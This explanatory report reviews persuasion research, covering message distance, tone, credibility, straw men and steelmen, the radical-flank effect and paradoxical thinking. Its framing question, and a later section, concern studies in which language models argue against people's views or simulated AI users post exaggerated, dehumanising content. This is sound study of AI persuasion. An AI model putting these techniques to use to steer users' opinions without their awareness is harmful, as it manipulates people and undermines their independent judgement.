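# Why moderate, well-reasoned opposing arguments can persuade more than extreme ones, and what that means for AI persuasion

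## What makes an argument moderate, and how persuasion is measured

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person thinks or does with a message. Psychologists have studied it for about a century, and political scientists and, more recently, AI researchers study it too. A common observation is that people are persuaded more by moderate, well-reasoned opposing arguments than by extreme ones. Whether that is true depends on what "moderate" means, and the word has at least four meanings.

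Suppose a woman who believes that tuition at public universities should be free reads one of two essays. The calm essay proposes means-tested fees, which rise with family income and fall to zero for poorer students. Its author grants that free tuition is simple to run and treats every student alike, but argues that much of the money goes to families who would have paid anyway, and that the same sum could cover rent for students who cannot afford to live away from home. The angry essay attacks people who want "handouts". Its author says that supporters of free tuition expect everyone else to pay for their parties, and demands an end to all public money for universities.

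Suppose the calm essay shifts her view a little and the angry one does not. It would be natural to credit moderation, but the two essays differ in four respects at once:

- The position in the calm essay lies closer to her own. Researchers call the gap between the position a message argues for and the position the listener holds message discrepancy, or simply distance.
- The calm essay is civil in tone, and the angry one is insulting.
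- The calm essay contains a fair account of her side, which she would recognise. The angry one contains a caricature.
- The calm essay offers reasons that bear on the question, while the angry one has almost none.

Any of these could have moved her, and they need not go together. A professor can argue courteously for an extreme position, such as closing every public university, and a columnist can call students parasites while asking only for a small registration fee. One writer can describe the argument for free tuition accurately but answer it only with a story about a lazy cousin, while another brings excellent figures on who benefits from subsidies but misdescribes what the other side wants. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Rob Bensinger, a writer on reasoning and argument, suggests that the best public manner for his own intellectual community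 would combine a friendly, patient style with being unapologetic about inflammatory opinions.

An experiment that compares only the calm essay with the angry one therefore cannot show which ingredient mattered. The researcher has to vary one ingredient and keep the others the same, for instance by writing a polite and a rude version of the means-tested proposal with the same reasons in both. Testing every combination of the four ingredients, with two levels of each, takes sixteen essays. The calm author may also start from a premise the reader already accepts, such as that poor students deserve the most help. This ingredient often accompanies moderation, though people seldom have it in mind when they say "moderate".

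### Moderate for whom

The distance between a message and a listener's view depends on the listener as well as the message. Imagine a scale on which 0 means that students pay the full cost of their education and 100 means that nobody pays anything. The woman in the example stands at 95. If means-tested fees sit at 60, the calm essay is 35 points from her view. The same essay is 5 points from a man at 55 and 50 points from a man at 10, who is on the other side of it. A commentator would call a position of 50 centrist, but it is farther from the woman than means-tested fees are. A message close to her view might sit at 85, perhaps a proposal to charge only the children of the very rich, which many people near the middle of the scale would consider radical.

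"Moderate" can mean near the political centre or near the listener's own position, and the two coincide only for listeners who are themselves near the centre. The measured gap can also differ from psychological discrepancy, which is how far away a position feels. A gap of thirty-five points may feel like a detail of policy to one supporter of free tuition and a betrayal to another. Psychologists describe this difference using latitudes, the ranges of positions a person finds acceptable or unacceptable.

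Distance also affects what it means to persuade "more". Suppose the essay at 60 and a second essay at 10 each bring the woman down from 95 to 90. Both essays move her 5 points, but that is 5 of the 35 points between her starting position and the first essay's, and 5 of the 85 between hers and the second's. An advocate who wants the largest shift in opinion will care about the number of points, and may have a reason to argue for a position far from the audience's.

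### Straw men, steelmen and iron men

A straw man unfairly distorts and weakens an opponent's position to make it easier to attack. Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, give an example from philosophy. One philosopher reports a proposal to amend the costly and stressful system of job interviews at an academic conference. Another replies that "completely abandoning the system" would be undesirable. The reply exaggerates how far the proposal departs from the current system by treating a small change as a total one.

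Aikin and Casey distinguish two relatives of the straw man. A weak man is the weakest of the other side's real arguments, which the critic reports accurately and then refutes as though that refuted the whole case. A hollow man is a silly position that nobody in particular holds, which the critic attributes to "some people". The remark about parties in the angry essay is a hollow man. Aikin and Casey think these moves are fallacious because they use distortion to close the discussion early and to suggest that the opponent is not worth hearing. Distortion alone is not a fallacy in their view, since teachers often exaggerate and simplify to good effect. If they are right, a fallacious straw man usually insults the opponent, so an experimenter will find it hard to vary fairness without also varying tone.

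A steelman is the strongest fair version of an opposing position. Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, gives examples of *steel man* from 2011 and 2012, and in both the term implies that the critic answers a better argument than the one the opponent gave. A faithful restatement, by contrast, adds nothing, and the opponent would accept it as accurate. The usual test of a faithful restatement is the Ideological Turing Test, named by Bryan Caplan. A person passes it by stating an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold it.

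Bensinger argues that civility, faithful restatement and steelmanning are separate norms, and that the word "charity" does harm by blurring them. He would keep steelmanning for private brainstorming and use restatement in conversation. Zack Davis's reply, *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024), argues nearly the opposite, that someone who wants the truth about tuition should repair a flawed argument wherever they find it and has little need to imitate the person who made it. A commenter on Davis's essay proposed steelmanning when considering a position and restating when trying to persuade a particular person, since persuasion must start from what that person believes. This division suits the study of persuasion better than either Bensinger's view or Davis's.

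Someone who tries to improve an opponent's argument can also end up with one the opponent doesn't hold. In *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, the philosopher Katharina Stevens distinguishes "egocentric" charity, which makes an argument strong by the interpreter's own standards, from "emic" charity, which seeks to understand why it seems strong to the person who offered it. Suppose the woman thinks of university as something a decent society simply provides, like a public library. An opponent who likes economics might rebuild her view as a claim about growth and then answer that claim. She would not recognise the argument as hers, and her actual reason would go unanswered. Stevens does not think emic charity is enough either, because one can understand a person's reasons thoroughly without ever treating them as possibly correct, so she recommends combining the two. The phrase "strong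 reasons" is ambiguous in the same way, since a reason may seem strong to a logician, to the persuader or to the listener, and only the listener's judgement directly affects whether she changes her view.

Aikin and Casey use "iron manning" to mean making an opponent's or an ally's argument stronger than it is, and they hold that this can be a fallacy too. In their main example, the American politician Eric Cantor denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended Cantor by replacing his claim with a more defensible one, that taxes fell overall under Reagan. The interviewer had been right about what Cantor actually said, but the substitution made a straw man of her by making her look careless. A reasonable-sounding restatement can therefore mislead an audience as well as a caricature can, and it is less likely to put readers on their guard.

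### How researchers measure a change of mind

The standard method is a randomised experiment. Suppose 900 people are to rate their agreement, from 0 to 100, with the statement that university should be free for everyone. A computer sends each of them at random to the calm essay, the angry essay or an essay about gardening. The gardening readers are the control group, and they show what opinion looks like without the message. Because chance alone decided who read what, the groups should otherwise be alike, and the effect of an essay is

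effect = average rating in the control group − average rating among the essay's readers

with the subtraction arranged so that a positive number means movement towards the essay's position. If the averages were 70 in the control group, 64 after the calm essay and 72 after the angry one, the calm essay would have an effect of 6 percentage points and the angry one an effect of −2. Movement away from the position a message argues for is called backlash, or attitude polarization. Without the gardening group the researcher would see a gap of 8 points between the essays and could not tell persuasion by one from backlash against the other. Averages have a weakness of their own here: if half the readers moved 10 points towards an essay and half moved 10 points away, the effect would be zero.

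Many studies also ask for opinions before the message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults rated political statements before and after talking with a large language model, an AI system that produces text. The researchers compared the later ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For one part of the work, they picked issues with middling public support so that ratings had room to move in either direction. The results from that part are therefore less informative about questions on which nearly everyone already agrees.

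Recording people's opinions before they read a message makes its effect easier to measure. People differ far more from one another than a short message is likely to change them, and the first rating lets the analyst remove much of that variation. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, argued for measuring opinions both before and after, which political scientists had tended to avoid for fear that the first answer would distort the second. A person who has just written down 95 may want to stay consistent with it, or may guess what the researcher hopes to see. Jordan, Trexler and Ollerenshaw, in *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, pointed out that a widespread change in practice was based on that single study, and repeated part of it on a large scale. Having everyone read both essays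 carries another risk, because the calm essay may seem calmer right after the angry one.

Results come in two main units. A percentage-point effect is the average difference in agreement on the 0 to 100 scale. A standardised effect, written *d*, divides that difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely opinions are spread:

*d* = difference between the averages ÷ standard deviation

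A six-point shift is a *d* of 0.2 if the standard deviation is 30 and 0.4 if it is 15, so the same shift looks twice as large in a group whose members mostly agree. *Attitudes and Attitude Change* (Albarracin and Shavitt, 2018) translates a *d* of 0.24 into shares of people: about 59% of those who received a message are more favourable than the median person who did not, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. Neither points nor *d* shows how many people switched sides. Albarracin and Shavitt define attitude change as a move from one category to another, such as from favour to disfavour. By that definition, a supporter who moves from 95 to 85 has not changed her attitude, but her ten-point shift still counts toward her group's total change.

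Most experiments take the second rating within minutes, so researchers need a follow-up to find out whether any change lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted some participants after a month. The survey article *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes such follow-ups as rare. It also separates changes of opinion from "perceived" persuasiveness, which is how convincing participants say they found a text. The distinction matters for moderate arguments because the woman might rate the calm essay as fair, intelligent and well written even if her opinion stays at 95.

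An argument can also change different things. It can change an attitude, which is an evaluation such as approval of free tuition, a factual belief, such as whether fees deter poorer applicants, or behaviour, such as signing, donating or voting. Albarracin and Shavitt note that psychologists once included readiness to act in the definition of an attitude but later removed it, because liking a candidate does not guarantee a vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured both attitudes and behaviour. Participants rated their support for a real petition on a seven-point scale, and could then sign it on a separate website with their name and email address. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. For behaviour, "percentage points" refers to the share of people who acted, so a 5-point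 rise in signatures is a different quantity from a 5-point rise in average agreement.

### The two claims

The claim about people is that a counter-attitudinal argument, meaning one against a view the listener already holds, changes listeners' views more when it is moderate than when it is extreme. Since "moderate" has four meanings, this is four claims, and some may be true while others are false. Testing each claim requires a comparison that changes only one feature of the argument, with a control group to detect backlash.

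The claim about AI is that a system producing plausible, moderate arguments could shift public opinion more than crude propaganda does. Crude propaganda is heavy-handed, hostile or plainly false political messaging. The alternative is plausible slanted content, which is mostly accurate and reasonable in tone but selected or framed to favour one conclusion. The claim about AI does not follow from the claim that moderate arguments can persuade people more than extreme ones. Calm essays might persuade the average reader more than angry ones do, but still change public opinion little if few people read them or the effect fades within a week. An AI system might also outdo crude propaganda for reasons unrelated to moderation, such as the number of facts it can supply or its ability to answer each reader's objections.

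## How far a message can stand from the listener's view

Distance is the easiest part of moderation to measure, and since the 1950s psychologists have been fitting curves to how much opinion changes as a message moves further from the listener's view. Change might rise with distance and then fall, so that a middling distance works best. It might keep rising, as a fixed share of the gap. Or people might move by roughly the same number of points whatever the distance. As far as distance goes, moderate arguments persuade more only if change rises and then falls. The evidence is divided, but roughly, change tends to fall off at large distances when the source is easy to doubt, and to keep rising when the listener has little at stake.

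### Social judgment theory

The best-known argument that persuasion rises and then falls as a message moves further from the listener's view is social judgment theory, which the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out in 1961. They borrowed the idea from experiments on the senses. People who have just lifted a very heavy object judge other objects to be lighter than they would after lifting a light one. The first object serves as an anchor, a standard for judging the others. Sherif and Hovland proposed that people judge opinions in the same way, with their own position as the anchor.

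The positions around a person's anchor fall into three ranges. The latitude of acceptance contains the positions she finds acceptable, including the one she likes best. The latitude of rejection contains the positions she finds objectionable, and the latitude of non-commitment contains those she neither accepts nor objects to. Researchers can map the ranges by asking her to sort statements into piles, from most acceptable to most offensive.

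Suppose the supporter of free tuition, who stands at 95 on the 100-point scale, accepts anything from 80 upwards, objects to anything below 55 and has no strong feelings about what lies between. She compares each message with her anchor, and the comparison distorts how she sees the message. A proposal at 85, to charge only the children of the very rich, falls within her latitude of acceptance and seems closer to her view than it is, which psychologists call assimilation. She may decide that the author basically agrees with her, which gives her no reason to change her view. A proposal at 45, to charge everyone about half the cost, falls within her latitude of rejection and seems further away than it is, which is called contrast. She may hear it as a plan to end public universities. Psychological discrepancy is therefore smaller than the measured distance when a message is close to her view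 and larger when it is far away.

Her opinion then changes according to where the message landed. A message near her anchor changes it little, because it leaves little room to move and feels much like what she already thinks. If the message is deep in her latitude of rejection, she stays put or even moves away from it, which many psychologists call a boomerang effect and this report counts as backlash. The theory predicts that the most persuasive message is the most distant one that she does not yet find objectionable. In this example, that is a message at about 55, which is 40 points from her own view and close to the middle of the scale.

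How far a message can stand from a listener's view before she rejects it depends on what Sherif called ego-involvement, or how central an issue is to a person's life and identity. Belonging to a group with a known stand on the issue is a common sign of it. If the woman had organised marches for free tuition for ten years, she would already have argued over and judged every compromise, so few positions would leave her indifferent. The cause would also be part of who she is, so conceding would mean giving up more than a policy preference. She might accept only positions above 90 and object to everything below 85. The calm essay at 60 would then fall far inside her latitude of rejection, although another supporter at 95, whose view is also 35 points from the essay, would consider it with an open mind.

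This flexibility is useful, but it can make the theory hard to refute. When a message fails, a researcher can always say that it fell in the listener's latitude of rejection. The theory is testable only if researchers measure the latitudes before listeners receive the message, or at least test whether attitude change declines when the message is far from the listener's view.

*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (Allahverdyan and Galstyan, 2014) turns the theory into a formal model. It treats an opinion as a spread of probabilities over several positions instead of a single point. The listener averages her probabilities with the persuader's, then pulls the result back towards the positions she already thought possible. She does not change her opinion if the two spreads are identical or do not overlap at all, and she changes it most somewhere in between. Allahverdyan and Galstyan built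 the two cases of no change into the model on purpose, so it shows that the theory's assumptions are consistent, but experiments are needed to establish whether people behave this way.

### Why the source matters

*The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change* (Nemecek, 1985) describes early experiments that seemed to contradict each other. In 1957, Hovland, Harvey and Sherif found that messages moderately distant from the listener's view changed opinions, while very near and very distant ones hardly did. Three years later, Philip Zimbardo led students to believe that a close friend disagreed with them, and found that they changed their opinions most when the disagreement was largest.

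Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963), in *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, thought that a larger disagreement could produce either more or less opinion change, depending on how much people trust the source. They started from cognitive dissonance theory, which says that people feel an unpleasant tension when they meet an opinion that conflicts with their own, and try to get rid of it. In conversation, a person might do this by persuading the other side or looking for allies. Someone reading a printed text alone can only change her mind or decide that the author is not worth listening to. She could not dismiss a perfectly credible author, so a larger disagreement would change her opinion more. A moderately credible author can persuade her to make a small change, but when the disagreement is large, she will find it easier to dismiss the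 author.

Aronson and his co-authors varied credibility and distance independently, and the results largely matched their reasoning. With a highly credible source, opinion change increased from small to moderate distances and did not significantly decline at larger ones. With a moderately credible source, opinion change rose and then fell as distance increased.

Bochner and Insko suspected that even a highly credible source would fail to persuade if its message was far enough from the listener's view. In 1966 they tested messages recommending between eight hours of sleep a night and none. With the highly credible source, opinion change still rose linearly as the recommendations became more extreme. It dropped sharply at the most extreme recommendation, but the drop was not statistically significant. Nemecek takes the drop as a hint that every source has a limit, and concludes from the whole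 group of studies that a moderately credible source reaches its limit sooner. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because readers might have rejected the recommendation of no sleep for its absurdity rather than its distance from their own view. A political position can be just as far from a listener's view without being absurd.

Credibility also depends on what the source says. In 1966 Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had a convicted mobster and a prosecutor each argue either for or against more power for law enforcement. Both were more persuasive, and seemed more credible, when they argued against their own interest. The mobster arguing for stronger law enforcement did at least as well as the prosecutor arguing for it. Findings like this led Stan Kaplowitz and Edward Fink to suspect that distance experiments were really measuring the effect of surprise. People tend to expect a stranger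 to hold ordinary views much like their own, so a message far from the listener's view is usually also far from what the listener expected.

Nemecek tested 183 students at a small liberal arts college to see whether surprise explains the effect of a message's distance from the listener's view. He chose sources whose views the students could guess and paired them with messages so that he could vary distance and surprise independently. He expected the effect of distance to disappear once he controlled for surprise, but it did not, which is good evidence that distance matters in its own right. It also means that anyone who compares a moderate message with an extreme one should check what the audience expected from the source.

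### Change as a constant share of the gap

The rival finding is that people move a fixed fraction of the way towards a message, however far away it is. The change is *b* × *D*, where *D* is the distance and *b* is the fraction. If *b* is one quarter, someone moves 5 points when the message is 20 points away and 20 points when it is 80 away.

Cohen (1971), in *Models of Attitude Change in the Passive Communication Paradigm*, compared this rule with formal versions of several theories. Participants got to know five members of an imaginary drama club through written sketches and videotaped self-portraits. Each member then described the other four, which gave twenty messages, and participants rated the members after each one. Their opinions moved by a constant fraction of the distance between their own view and the message's, regardless of what they thought of the speaker. Cohen pointed out that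 social judgment theory could still be consistent with this result if participants were not very involved. They probably did care less about an invented drama club than people do about abortion or taxes.

*A New Look at the Relation Between Discrepancy and Change* also supports a straight-line relation, which fitted best of the five mathematical models tested in two experiments. But at equal distances, people moved less when the source was on the opposite side of the middle of the scale. A woman at 95 who reads an essay at 60 can move towards it and still support free tuition. A man at 65 who reads an essay at 30 faces the same gap of 35 points, but the essay's author is an opponent of free tuition. In the experiments, this extra resistance appeared only when people were aware that their position and the source's differed in kind, with one "for" and the other "against".

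Research on advice provides much more data to support the idea that people shift further when a message is further from their own view. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people estimated quantities such as the calories in food, saw an adviser's estimate and then gave a final answer. The advice differed from their first estimate by 5% to 150%. The further away it was, the more they changed their answer. In the largest experiment, the change grew more slowly at long distances, but it did not start to shrink in any of the six.

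The share of the gap that people closed followed a different pattern. It was small for very near advice, peaked when the advice was about 64% away from the first estimate, and then seemed to decline slightly. Near advice had little effect mostly because people often ignored it altogether, apparently regarding it as the same answer as their own, though it did make them more confident. *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking* similarly reports that distant advice moved estimates further in absolute terms, even though people gave it less weight than near advice.

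Some of the disagreement about distance arises because influence can be measured in points or as a share of the gap between the message and the listener's view. If a message 20 points away moves a listener 8 points and a message 80 points away moves her 16, influence has doubled in points but halved as a share of the gap. A moderate argument that is very close to the listener's view may also leave her more certain of what she already thought.

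Opinions on social questions might behave differently from estimates of the calories in a sandwich, because they can be part of a person's identity. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) tested such opinions in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*. In their first study, 89 sociology students at the University of Groningen rated 31 issues on a scale from 0 to 100. They then saw another student's rating of a single issue, rated that issue again, and did the same with other students and issues. They shifted more towards distant opinions than near ones. The fitted curve implies a shift of about 8 points at a distance of 40 and about 17 points at a distance of 80.

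The second study, with 100 students, tested for backlash by making some partners less likeable. Participants learned, for example, that the partner had betrayed them in a game or had chosen to send them a stigmatising message. After they saw the partner's opinion, 8.7% of their ratings moved away from it, compared with 7.4% when the researchers had not tried to create dislike. That difference could be due to chance. The test was mild, though, because average liking fell only from about 60 to 57 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The partners were also anonymous, and participants did not see them as members of a rival group. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) still describes the evidence that distance or dislike pushes opinions away as unreliable.

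Measurement error may explain part of the straight line in the Groningen data. People rarely give exactly the same rating twice. Suppose a student whose settled view is 70 happens to answer 80 the first time. A source at 20 then appears to be 60 points away instead of 50, and when she goes back to 70 on the second rating, she appears to have moved 10 points towards the source. Errors like this create larger apparent shifts at larger distances even if the source had no influence. They could also explain why students in the first study who agreed exactly with the source moved away from it by about 4 points on average, since any change from a distance of zero is a move away. A control group that rated the issues twice without seeing anyone else's opinion would have helped to separate these errors from the source's influence.

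The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that everyone who receives persuasive information moves in the same direction by about the same amount. If that holds for tuition fees, an essay at 0, which argues that students should pay the full cost, would bring a supporter at 95 and a sceptic at 30 down by about the same few points, although it is more than three times as far from the supporter's view as from the sceptic's. In that case, the shift would neither be a constant share of the distance nor rise and then fall as distance grows. However, Coppock compares different people who receive the same information, whereas Aronson and his co-authors gave messages at different distances. People who stand far from a message may also differ from the rest in how much they know or care, and those differences could hide an effect of distance.

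### A formula for the best distance

In 1983 Fink and his colleagues proposed a formula that can produce both the straight line and the rise and fall. Huang, Fink and Cai (2021), in *Psychological Discrepancy in Message-Induced Belief Change*, explain it and test it against three alternatives. The starting point is that a person's new position is a weighted average of her old position and the position in the message. The 1983 model adds a discount, so that the message counts for less the further away it feels:

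new position = (*w*₀·*s*₀ + *w*·Δ·*s*) ÷ (*w*₀ + *w*·Δ)

Δ = *e*^(−γψ)

ψ = *kD*/*P*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *s*₀ is the listener's position before the message, and *s* is the position the message argues for.
- *w*₀ is the weight of her existing position, which is larger if she holds it firmly.
- *w* is the weight of the message before any discount. It is larger if the source is more credible.
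- Δ (delta) is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of the message.
- ψ (psi) is psychological discrepancy, or how far away the message feels.
- γ (gamma) sets how steeply the discount grows as ψ increases, and *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718.
- *D* is the measured distance between *s* and *s*₀, and *k* is a positive constant.
- *P* is the listener's perspective, meaning the width of the range of positions she takes into account, from the lowest to the highest.

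The last line of the formula, which relates ψ to *D* and *P*, is a later addition by Chung and Fink. Subtracting the old position from the new one gives the amount of change:

change = *D* × *w*Δ ÷ (*w*₀ + *w*Δ)

A greater distance gives the listener more room to move, but it also shrinks Δ and with it the share of the gap that she closes. Eventually the smaller share outweighs the larger gap, and she moves less. Without the discount, Δ would always be 1 and she would close the same share at every distance, which is Cohen's result.

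To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose *w*₀ = 1, the message has a weight of 1, and the constants combine so that Δ = *e*^(−0.05*D*). At a distance of 20 points, Δ is about 0.37, so the listener closes 0.37 ÷ 1.37, or about 27%, of the gap and moves 5.4 points. At 80 points, Δ is about 0.018, and she moves 1.4 points.

| Distance | Discount Δ | Change if *w* = 1 | Change if *w* = 3 | Change if *w* = 1 with no discount |
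|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.37 | 5.4 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 40 points | 0.14 | 4.8 | 11.6 | 20 |
| 80 points | 0.02 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 40 |

The source with a weight of 3 produces more change at 40 points than at 20, while the source with a weight of 1 produces less. A more credible source is therefore most persuasive at a greater distance, as the experiments on credibility suggested. The peaks are at about 26 points for the weaker source and 32 points for the stronger one. Tripling the weight roughly doubles the largest possible change, from 5.6 points to 12.1, but moves the best distance by only 6 points. With these numbers, credibility mainly makes a message more effective at every distance and lets the advocate be only slightly more extreme.

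The formula depends on the ratio between the weight of the message and the weight of the old position. If a message becomes three times as credible but the listener holds her view three times as firmly, the two changes cancel out, and the most persuasive position moves back towards hers. Social judgment theory similarly holds that involved people have narrower latitudes of acceptance. But it allows for backlash when a message is very far from the listener's view, whereas in the formula change shrinks towards zero and never becomes negative.

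### Testing the formula

Huang and colleagues ran an experiment with 448 online participants in the United States, who read about a fictitious bank robber. A sentencing guideline recommended ten years in prison, and most participants started out near that figure. To widen or narrow their perspective, the researchers then told them the longest sentence courts had supposedly given for this crime, which was 15, 30 or 50 years depending on the group. Finally, participants read that a judge had sentenced the robber to 15, 30 or 50 years, and they stated what sentence they thought was right.

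The participants' final sentences rose and then fell as the judge's sentence got longer, as the formula predicts. The overall trend was still significantly upward, so the judge's 50-year sentence seems to have moved people more than the 15-year sentence did. Only 15 of the 448 participants showed backlash, ending up below their starting position, and they were no more common among those who read about the longest sentence. Participants who had heard of a higher maximum also chose longer sentences.

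The discounting formula fitted the final answers best, but a model in which the message's position gets pulled back towards the listener fitted almost as well. The precise definition of psychological discrepancy, the ratio *D*/*P*, had weaker support, which Huang and colleagues call inconclusive. Participants gave the judge's decision less weight when it was further from their own view and when their perspective was narrow, but the ratio did not predict that weight as expected. It did help to predict their final sentences.

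The fall at long range may partly reflect a weakness in the design. In three of the nine groups, the judge's sentence was longer than the longest on record, so some participants may have dismissed it as a mistake or an abuse of power. The pattern did not differ significantly between groups with different maximums, which counts against this explanation, but such a difference could easily be missed with about fifty people per group. The "message" was also just a number from a judge, with no argument attached.

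*Mathematical models of message discrepancy*, a later paper in *Communication Theory*, revises the discount. In its model, attitude change keeps rising with distance unless an extreme message also damages something else that helps persuasion. The source's credibility is an obvious candidate. Distance alone would then do no harm, but a source with a modest reputation would lose it by saying something extreme, and only then would change begin to fall. This would reconcile much of the evidence, and it fits the experiments better than a universal limit on distance does, since the clearest falls came with moderately credible sources and the clearest straight-line increases came with low-stakes judgements. Nobody has yet tested the model across a range of political issues with strongly involved people, for whom social judgment theory predicts the fall will come soonest.

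### When an extreme message helps a moderate one

If psychological discrepancy depends on the range of positions a listener has in mind, an advocate can make a proposal feel closer without changing it. Fink and colleagues tested this in 1983 by showing people an extreme message and a moderate one in different orders. People who saw the extreme message first changed their beliefs more than those who saw the moderate one first. The proposed explanation is that the extreme message widened the range of positions people had in mind, so the moderate message seemed less distant.

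The formula can be used to estimate how large the effect could be. In the earlier example, *w* = 1 and a message 40 points away moves the listener 4.8 points. If an extreme message doubles her perspective *P*, psychological discrepancy halves and Δ rises from 0.14 to 0.37. The message 40 points away then moves her 10.8 points.

Everyone in the 1983 comparison saw both messages, so a difference in content cannot explain the result. Recency, the tendency to give more weight to whatever one reads last, still could, because those who saw the extreme message first read the moderate message last. The bank robbery experiment is also ambiguous. Hearing of a past 50-year sentence may have widened people's perspective, or the large number may have pulled their answers upwards.

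A moderate political group can gain support when its movement also has a radical flank, a part that makes more extreme demands or uses more extreme methods than the rest. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported experiments on this in 2022, using animal rights and climate activism as topics. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical group in the same movement, because the moderate group then seemed less radical. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but a radical agenda did not. This is hard to explain by distance between positions, since extreme demands should then have produced the effect too. The experiments also measured support for an organisation, which people can give without changing their minds about its cause.

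Extreme messages can also work by being rejected. In paradoxical thinking, the persuader takes the listener's own side and exaggerates it to the point of absurdity. The listener rejects the exaggeration and may then hold her original view less firmly. Someone who wanted the supporter of free tuition to reconsider might tell her that universities should also pay for students' holidays, since any cost is an injustice. The persuader is using backlash deliberately, arguing for a position beyond the listener's own so that she moves the other way.

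*The psychology of paradoxical thinking* (Dolan, 2026) describes three recent experiments in which Yaffe, Kochav and Lifshin tried the technique on attitudes to prostitution. In the first, 231 adults read one of four articles that gave the same facts, including some about psychological harm, but ended differently. One concluded that prostitution should be allowed because it gives women easy money, which the researchers regarded as a moderate exaggeration. Another concluded that it should continue because men enjoy it, which they regarded as an extreme one. A third called for an end to prostitution because of the harm, and a fourth drew no conclusion. Readers of the "easy money" article had less favourable attitudes to prostitution afterwards than readers of the critical or neutral articles. The "men enjoy it" article made no reliable difference.

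In the second experiment, with 103 Hebrew-speaking Israelis, the result was reversed, and the "men enjoy it" article lowered approval more than the "easy money" article or the critical one. Lifshin was surprised that many people accepted the easy money argument. A third experiment, with 97 people, compared only the "men enjoy it" article with the critical one. Those who disagreed more strongly with the exaggerated article had less favourable attitudes to prostitution, which fits the idea that rejecting the article causes the effect. The exaggerated articles did not directly make people more willing to sign a petition for a ban in any of the experiments. The researchers found only an indirect link, in which people with less favourable attitudes were more willing to sign.

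These results are too unstable to guide anyone, because the samples were small, many participants failed attention checks, and the version that worked changed from one experiment to the next. A deeper problem is that the researchers measured attitudes only after participants read the articles, so the results do not show which readers approved of prostitution to begin with. The technique requires exaggerating the reader's own view, which the articles did only for readers who approved. Readers who already disapproved saw a bad argument from the other side and might have hardened their views against it, which would be ordinary backlash rather than a paradoxical effect. Lifshin himself warns that a badly judged message could strengthen the attitude it was meant to weaken.

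### Distance in AI-written messages

No experiment seems to have varied how far an AI-written message's position is from the reader's view while keeping tone and quality the same, at least among the preprints where such work usually appears first. Several studies come close, but each measures distance without varying it, varies something else, or varies distance and tone together.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of 1,500 people, found that participants who already leaned towards the chatbot's assigned stance reacted with less anger and fewer counterarguments, as social judgment theory predicts. But the researchers did not assign people their initial opinions, so those who started far from the chatbot's stance may have differed in other ways, such as in how much they cared about the issue. Older research also gives reason for caution about counterarguments.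 According to Huang and colleagues, Kaplowitz and Fink at first found no link between a message's distance from people's views and the number of counterarguments they produced. They found one only when people had more time to think, which a long conversation with a chatbot might give them.

Wu, Jobanputra and Demberg (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied the detail and confidence of AI answers in an experiment with 304 people. How much participants thought the AI agreed with them affected how their beliefs changed, but the researchers did not set that level of agreement. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 7,996 readers gave their opinions before and after reading human and AI paragraphs. It compared the paragraphs by how much AI assistance had distorted them, not by how far they were from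 the reader's view.

The simulated social network in *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025) shows how easily a message's distance from the reader's view can be confused with its wording. The AI users with the most extreme opinions were told to write emotionally, exaggerate and dehumanise opponents. If readers are put off by such posts, the hostile wording could be the whole reason. The simulation also does not test social judgment theory, because the designers programmed the AI users to change their opinions according to set latitudes of acceptance.

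The missing experiment would not be hard to run. A language model could write equally polite and long essays on tuition fees that argue for positions at 85, 60, 35 and 10. Independent readers would rate tone and quality, and the researchers would discard essays that stood out on either. They would then randomly assign the essays to people whose opinions and latitudes they had already measured, while a control group read about gardening. Equal quality would be the hardest condition to meet, because some extreme positions have fewer good arguments in their favour. In those cases, a moderate essay may persuade more mainly because its author had better arguments to choose from, rather than because its position is closer to the reader's.

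## Why hostile arguments harden opinions and civil ones soften them

Tone may matter as well as distance. Velez and Liu (2025) tested this in *Confronting Core Issues* by having a language model argue against the political opinions people cared about most. Civil arguments left those opinions unchanged or weakened them somewhat, while hostile ones made people more willing to make sacrifices for them. The full results are more mixed than this summary. They also bear on an older dispute about whether even polite opposing arguments make people hold their views more strongly.

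### The motivated-reasoning account

In motivated reasoning, a person's wishes steer their thinking towards a particular conclusion. Taber and Lodge (2006) argue in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* that people want to be accurate but also want to defend what they already believe, and that politics stirs up feelings that push them towards defending those beliefs. For example, someone who hears Hillary Clinton's name feels liking or dislike for her before remembering that she was a senator. Taber and Lodge call such emotionally charged thoughts "hot cognitions".

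Suppose the supporter of free tuition reads an essay against it. She feels irritated at once, so she reads suspiciously, thinks of objections and remembers a friend who dropped out because of fees. She would scrutinize an essay on her own side much less, though she may believe she is being fair. By the end she has more reasons for her view and holds it more strongly.

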